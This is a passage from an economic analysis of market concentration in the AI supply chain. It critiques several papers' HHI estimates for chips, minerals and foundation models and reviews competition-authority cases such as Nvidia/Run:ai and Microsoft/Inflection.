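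His paper gives only the leading share for memory, about 57%, but the other shares can be worked out from his index of 4,174. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron hold the entire market, so the two smaller suppliers have 43% between them. Shares of 22% and 21% reproduce his figure: 57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. If the leader took one more percentage point from the second-largest supplier, the index would rise by about 70.

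Akimitsu squares only the market shares of the firms his sources name, so his figures are minimums. For packaging, the remaining 10% of the market could add at most 100 points. For memory, the named firms account for the whole market.

Akimitsu also gives each figure a confidence label. "Measured" figures are official statistics or primary counts, "derived" figures are calculated from measured parts, "modeled" figures are estimates with stated assumptions, and "proxy" figures are substitutes, such as cloud revenue used in place of installed capacity. The labels are helpful but give no margin of error. The memory and packaging shares come from the market-research firms Counterpoint and TrendForce, and Akimitsu accepts that such estimates carry less authority than official mineral statistics.

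Akimitsu's main claim is that concentration rises "upstream", from AI models towards raw materials. His figures show that chips and their inputs are far more concentrated than cloud computing, but they don't show a steady rise. He leaves accelerators off the index, but they would score at least 7,396 based on the 86% market share he reports. That is well above memory and the software used to design chips (2,030), both of which are further upstream. Within minerals, the index falls further upstream. For copper, it is 2,584 for refining, 1,206 for mining and 745 for reserves in the ground. Akimitsu reports this pattern and uses it to argue that countries, not geology, created the concentration in refining.

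The comparison also mixes firms with countries. The figure of 8,649 for graphite processing is the square of China's 93% share. If ten equal Chinese companies did that processing, they would contribute about 865 to an index of firms. In Akimitsu's data on AI developers, the index by country is about ten times the index by firm. A country share is the right measure for the risk of an export ban, because one government can stop all its companies from exporting. But an index of country shares should not be compared with the American merger threshold, which applies to firms.

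A high index also does not show how much harm a supplier could do by raising its price. Akimitsu points out that the effect of a price increase on a product's cost depends on the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1%, so the main danger is losing the supply. This argument is weaker for memory. By Epoch's estimates, high-bandwidth memory costs $10–20 per gigabyte. The 141 gigabytes in Nvidia's H200 chip would therefore cost about $1,400 to $2,800, or 5 to 10% of the chip's selling price of about $28,000.

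The index also measures concentration only among sellers. Epoch AI found that four buyers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, together used more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the main type of advanced packaging in 2025. Customers this large can bargain with TSMC and the memory makers, and can reserve so much capacity that a new chip designer cannot get any.

### Whether antitrust can reach these markets

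Antitrust authorities have acted against foreign chipmakers, so Akimitsu's argument that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are in foreign or state hands is too strong where companies are concerned. The European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a note to the OECD, lists three Commission cases against American chipmakers. Intel paid computer makers to halt or delay products that contained rivals' processors. Qualcomm sold chips below cost to drive out a competitor, and the EU's General Court confirmed the Commission's decision against it in 2024. Broadcom gave binding commitments in 2020 that limited its use of exclusive deals, some of them with worldwide effect. An OECD background note of the same title (Jackson and Hogg, 2025) also includes enforcement against a cartel in DRAM, the type of memory chip from which high-bandwidth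 memory is made.

Akimitsu's claim is more accurate for governments and for monopolies that no one has abused. A US or EU competition authority can stop a dominant supplier from excluding rivals, wherever that supplier is based, but it cannot overrule a Chinese export licence or create a second maker of lithography machines.

### A merger that leaves the index unchanged

In 2024 the European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up. Run:ai makes orchestration software, which distributes computing jobs among GPUs so that fewer sit idle. The deal was too small to require notification in the EU, but Italy's competition authority referred it to the Commission.

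In announcing its decision, the Commission said that the two companies' activities did not overlap. In each market, one of them had a share of zero, so the change in HHI was zero. If Nvidia had 90% of data-centre GPUs, for example, the change would be 2 × 90 × 0 = 0. A deal like this cannot trigger the American presumption, however large the buyer's market share.

The Commission therefore examined whether Nvidia could use its position in one market to harm competition in the other. It considered whether Nvidia might first make its GPUs incompatible with rival orchestration software, which would push customers towards Run:ai, and then make Run:ai work badly with rival GPUs. *EU watchdog probes potential Nvidia hardware bundling as it scrutinises Run:ai deal* (Foo, 2024) reported that officials also asked Nvidia's customers whether anyone had required or induced them, for example with discounts,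 to buy orchestration software and hardware together.

ARTICLE 19 (2024), which campaigns for freedom of expression, submitted its concerns to the Commission. It argued that Run:ai could significantly improve the performance of Nvidia's already leading GPUs and lower the cost of developing AI, at a time when customers were becoming more dependent on Nvidia. Better performance and lower costs also benefit customers, which makes such deals hard to judge.

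On 20 December 2024 the Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions. It found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs but had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to block rival software, because tools that ensure compatibility were widely available. Run:ai's competitors confirmed this, which is fairly strong evidence because they had the most to lose. Run:ai also had no significant position in its own market, and customers could use other suppliers or write their own software.

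Mergers can face conditions when customers have fewer alternatives. In 2023 the Commission reviewed Broadcom's purchase of VMware, whose software lets one server do the work of several. Broadcom had only one competitor in a type of adapter that connects servers to storage, and the Commission approved the deal only after Broadcom promised to keep VMware's software open to other hardware makers.

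## Foundation models: one market, several indices

Foundation models are large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses. Published indices for them range from 360 to more than 5,500. Analysts can estimate revenue for chips and cloud computing, but model developers rarely publish what they earn from their models, so researchers have calculated the index from shares of whatever they could count.

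*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) calculated an index for paid access to language models, while Akimitsu used data on traffic and model releases. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) instead counted publicly reported links between companies. Two more index values follow from estimates of customers' spending reproduced in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). These two are minimums because 24% of the spending went to Amazon and smaller suppliers whose individual shares are missing.

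| Source | What the shares measure | Date | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Market shares estimated from an unnamed proxy | Early 2023; early 2026 | 4,558; 2,086 |
| Korinek and Vipra | Spending, with OpenAI and Microsoft separate | End of 2023 | At least 2,470 |
| Korinek and Vipra | Spending, with OpenAI and Microsoft as one firm | End of 2023 | At least 4,810 |
| Akimitsu | Use through one routing platform | July 2026 | 1,149 |
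| Akimitsu | Model releases, by developer | 2025 | About 490 |
| Akimitsu | Model releases, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 (provisional) |
| Cen and colleagues | Reported links between companies | 2022 to 2026 | 360 |

### Where the pricing study's shares come from

Du's figures show falling concentration and seem comparable with a merger threshold. OpenAI's share falls from 65% to 34%, the Chinese developer DeepSeek rises from nothing to 13% within 18 months, and the combined share of the four largest firms drops from about 95% to 81%. OpenAI's decline alone lowers the index by 65² − 34² = 3,069 points, which exceeds the total fall of 2,472 because the growth of its rivals adds back about 600. The trend therefore depends almost entirely on two estimates of OpenAI's share.

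Du gives no source for either estimate. The paper uses three datasets: list prices for 318 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection; Epoch AI's records of how models were trained; and 62 price records Du compiled by hand. None of them includes sales data. Du acknowledges having to estimate market shares from a proxy because data on transaction volumes were lacking, but doesn't say what the proxy was.

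The 2023 figure may come from round estimates, since shares of 65, 12, 10, 8 and 5% give exactly 4,558 if the last 5% is counted as one firm. The price records come close to the 2026 figures. OpenAI accounts for 22 of the 62 records, and squaring each developer's share of them gives an index of 2,149, with 79% for the top four. This may be a coincidence, since DeepSeek has only 8% of the records. If the records were the proxy, the index would measure how often Du recorded a company's prices rather than how much the company sold.

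Du classes an HHI of 2,086 as "moderately concentrated", using the 2010 US threshold for high concentration of 2,500 instead of the current 1,800. On Du's own shares, the four largest firms contribute at least 1,890 points, so the market is highly concentrated by the current standard no matter how the other 19% is divided. Du also concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust intervention has become less urgent. OpenAI has probably lost share since early 2023, when it had few serious rivals, but the estimates are too weak to show how concentrated the market is now.

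### Traffic, releases and links

Akimitsu's figure of 1,149 describes use of OpenRouter on 20 July 2026, when the largest provider had 19% and no other reached 16%. Du put OpenAI's share at 34% only a few months earlier. It is far more likely that the two papers measure different things than that OpenAI lost almost half its share in that time.

OpenRouter handles only part of the demand. Its data exclude customers who buy directly from a developer or through a cloud company, as well as people who use a chatbot. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably spread their use more widely than others do. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity that month, but there is no evidence that they receive two-thirds of the world's spending on AI models. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy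 and a snapshot.

Traffic also differs from revenue because prices vary so much. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Suppose five developers process the same number of tokens, with four charging $0.50 per million and the fifth charging $10. The index is 2,000 by tokens but about 7,000 by revenue, because the fifth developer takes 83% of the revenue. These prices are well within the range that Du found.

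The release count is even further from a market share, because it gives every frontier model the same weight whether millions of people use it or nobody does. An index of 490 means that releases were as spread out as if about 20 developers had each released the same number. That is evidence of how many organisations can build such models, but only weak evidence of which models customers choose.

The 2026 index by country is 5,539, but it is based on only 23 models, split 16, 6 and 1. Moving one model from the leading country to the second would lower the index by about 340 points. The 2025 figure is more reliable because it covers 164 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American organisations 68, which gives an index of about 4,040 to 4,150, depending on how the other 17 are divided among countries.

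Cen and colleagues built their index from a map of the AI industry. They ran web searches on 36 model developers, gathered more than 13,000 documents (mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs), and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them. A company's share is its fraction of these relationships. The part of the map that covers models contains 1,204 companies and has an index of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 360 on the usual 10,000-point scale.

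A large contract and a small licence can each count as one link, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would raise the result. The figure is also low because every link has a company at each end. A monopolist that supplied all the other 1,203 companies would therefore have only half of the total, and the index would be about 2,500 instead of 10,000. The effective number of companies, 27.6, is also hard to interpret. Cen and colleagues treat it as a sign of concentration because it is below 36, the number of names they chose and searched for individually, but choosing and searching for those names makes them more prominent in the data.

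They also report that concentration in the whole network is rising, citing an upward trend in three measures. One of these, the effective number of companies, rises when the HHI falls, so by this measure the network is becoming less concentrated. The other two track inequality between companies, which can grow even as new companies join and lower the HHI.

### Where the market could end

Consumer chatbots and developer access to models are probably separate markets. A chatbot subscriber can't easily switch to developer access, which requires software to use, and a company that builds AI into its own product can't run that product on a chatbot subscription. A firm can also be strong in one market and weak in the other, so a combined index could hide high concentration in either.

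Another choice is whether to include all models or only the best. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026 but only eight that offered the best performance available at some price. The lowest possible index is 213 with 47 firms and 1,250 with eight.

Prices give some reason to treat the most capable models as a separate market. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $15. A few months later, according to Du's data, OpenAI still charged $10 for its next reasoning model, o3. Many customers evidently did not regard the cheaper model as a close substitute. But a price gap alone does not define a market, and the hypothetical monopolist test would need evidence of customers switching between models.

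Korinek and Vipra note that Meta's open-weight model Llama earned no revenue because it was free to download, so it has no share in an index based on spending, even though it limits what rivals can charge. An index based on use would include it, but its share could be credited to either the developer or the companies that host it. If an open-weight model handles 30% of all tokens and five hosts each run a fifth of that, crediting the developer adds 900 points to the index, whereas crediting the hosts adds 180. Crediting the hosts is better for questions about prices, because a developer cannot raise the price of a model that others already run freely, but the developer matters more for questions about who shapes the technology.

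### Fast-changing leaders and economies of scale

An index for a single date can mislead when the leading firms keep changing, because the formula depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on who holds them. Suppose five firms have 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10% of a market and rotate each year, so that each holds every position once in five years. The index is 2,550 every year, and the market looks both highly concentrated and stable. But each firm's average share over the five years is 20%, and the index calculated from those averages is 2,000.

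The OECD found similar turnover in the technology. The number of developers offering the best performance for a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and developers stayed in that group for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. These findings are good evidence that developers are under pressure to improve.

It is weaker evidence about market shares, on which the OECD says data are difficult to obtain. It uses benchmark scores and list prices, which show what developers offered, not what customers bought. Korinek and Vipra reported that 16 developers had surpassed the original version of GPT-4 by November 2024, and that users comparing answers would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI nevertheless had a significant lead in users and revenue, so developers can evidently lose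 a technical lead much faster than they lose customers.

Korinek and Vipra argue that concentration could still come later, because training a model is a large fixed cost and running it costs comparatively little. The cost of computing power for training frontier models had been roughly tripling each year. If training costs grow faster than developers' earnings, the market can support fewer firms. Suppose developers together earn $72 billion a year before training costs, and each must spend $6 billion on training. The market then has room for 12 equal firms, which gives an index of about 830. If earnings double each year while training costs triple, after three years there is room for only three firms, and the index is about 3,330. If earnings also tripled, there would still be room for 12.

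They also describe a feedback loop in which a developer with better AI can use it to build the next model faster and pull further ahead. Their evidence is cost trends and the history of digital platforms, not an observed rise in concentration among model developers. They say it is unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will grow faster. The market also became more competitive after their first draft, which described a clear leader in September 2023. About a year later, they called competition fierce.

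Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (*Contested Ground*, 2025) doubt that AI will follow the path of search engines and social media. One person's use of a chatbot does little to improve it for others, user data seem to bring only modest advantages, and developers can compete on price because most services are not free. Businesses in their survey also tended to use several providers at once. They accept that these conditions could change as AI products come to rely more on personal data. Three of the four authors had advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on antitrust.

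The OECD's findings are compatible with Korinek and Vipra's argument because the findings describe the market today and the argument is about its future. The OECD itself expects the structural risks to intensify. Today's competition is better documented than any future concentration, but concentration could still follow. Many digital platforms also competed fiercely and lost large sums for years before a few became dominant.

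### What the authorities examined

Competition authorities have mostly asked who controls the inputs to foundation models and whether partnerships tie rivals together. Their published summaries give no HHI for the models themselves.

In its first report on foundation models, in September 2023, the CMA proposed principles such as access to data and computing power and a mix of open and closed models. In its 2024 update, it warned about firms that control essential inputs, incumbents that could use their existing products to distort the market, and partnerships that could extend the power of the largest companies. It also tracked the supply of models by counting them, and Asoni and colleagues note that developers released more than 120 between the two reports. Like Akimitsu's count, this shows entry but not market share.

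The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The three cloud companies, which also developed their own models, had together invested more than $20 billion. In return they received equity, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The staff warned that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers. Investment and contractual rights are better measures of a cloud company's influence over a developer than market shares, because the company can have that influence without selling any models.

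The CMA came closest to an ordinary merger analysis in 2024. That March, Microsoft announced that it had hired almost the whole team, including two co-founders, of Inflection, a developer of models and a chatbot. It also obtained a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, in a deal that Korinek and Vipra put at $650 million. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats the arrangement as a merger even though Microsoft did not buy the company. The CMA considered consumer chatbots and foundation models separately, and cleared the deal on 4 September.

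For chatbots, the CMA looked at website visits, and Inflection's UK share was very small. City AM's *CMA clears Microsoft and Inflection AI partnership after merger ruling* quotes Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, as saying that Inflection was not a strong competitor to Microsoft's Copilot or to ChatGPT. Charles River Associates, which worked on the case, writes in *CMA clear Microsoft's hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review* that the CMA also relied on the degree of competition between foundation models.

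The change in HHI would have supported the same conclusion. If Microsoft had 30% of a market and Inflection 0.5%, the deal would raise the index by 30 points. Adding OpenAI's 39% to Microsoft's share would raise the change to 69 points, still below the American threshold of 100. But a calculation based on current sales would miss the main risk in hiring a team like Inflection's, which is the loss of products it might have built later.

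### Partly owned rivals

Bamford mentioned ChatGPT alongside Copilot because Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. The standard HHI can't represent a partial stake, because it counts two companies either as separate firms or as one. With the spending shares for the end of 2023, counting Microsoft and OpenAI as one firm raises the index by 2 × 39 × 30 = 2,340 points, almost as much as the decline that Du reported over three years.

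The modified HHI, which the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out in 2000, adds a term for partial ownership. If firm A is entitled to a fraction *β* of firm B's profits but has no influence over B, the formula is:

Modified HHI = HHI + *β* × *s*<sub>A</sub> × *s*<sub>B</sub>

When A raises its price, some of its customers move to B, and A recovers a fraction *β* of the profit that B makes from them. A therefore has less reason to keep its price low. B's incentives do not change, because it has no claim on A's profits and A cannot tell it what to do.

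If A has full control of B, the fraction *β* in the formula becomes *β* + 1/*β*. A would run B partly for its own benefit while bearing only a fraction *β* of any profit B lost. With full ownership, *β* is 1 and the added term is 2*s*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub>, the same as the change in HHI from a merger.

A hypothetical 25% stake in OpenAI would add about 290 points to the 2023 index of 2,470 if Microsoft had no influence over the company, and about 4,970 if it had full control, more than twice what a merger would add. Microsoft's actual influence was somewhere in between and hard to quantify. In a separate decision on the partnership, the CMA found that Microsoft had not moved from "material influence" over OpenAI to de facto control. Korinek and Vipra report that returns on Microsoft's first $1 billion investment were capped at 100 times the amount invested, so its claim on OpenAI's profits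 was not a simple percentage.

The modified index can also cover investors that own parts of several competing firms. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu used it this way in a 2018 study of US airlines and found higher fares on routes where the same shareholders owned more of the competing carriers. Critics objected that the correlation might not be causal, as others had about older studies of concentration and profits.

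Even a perfect measure of shared ownership would cover only part of the FTC's concerns. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, compete with it in models, and rent it computing power. The modified HHI can include the stakes, but it has no term for a supplier's power to withhold computing capacity or demand exclusivity.
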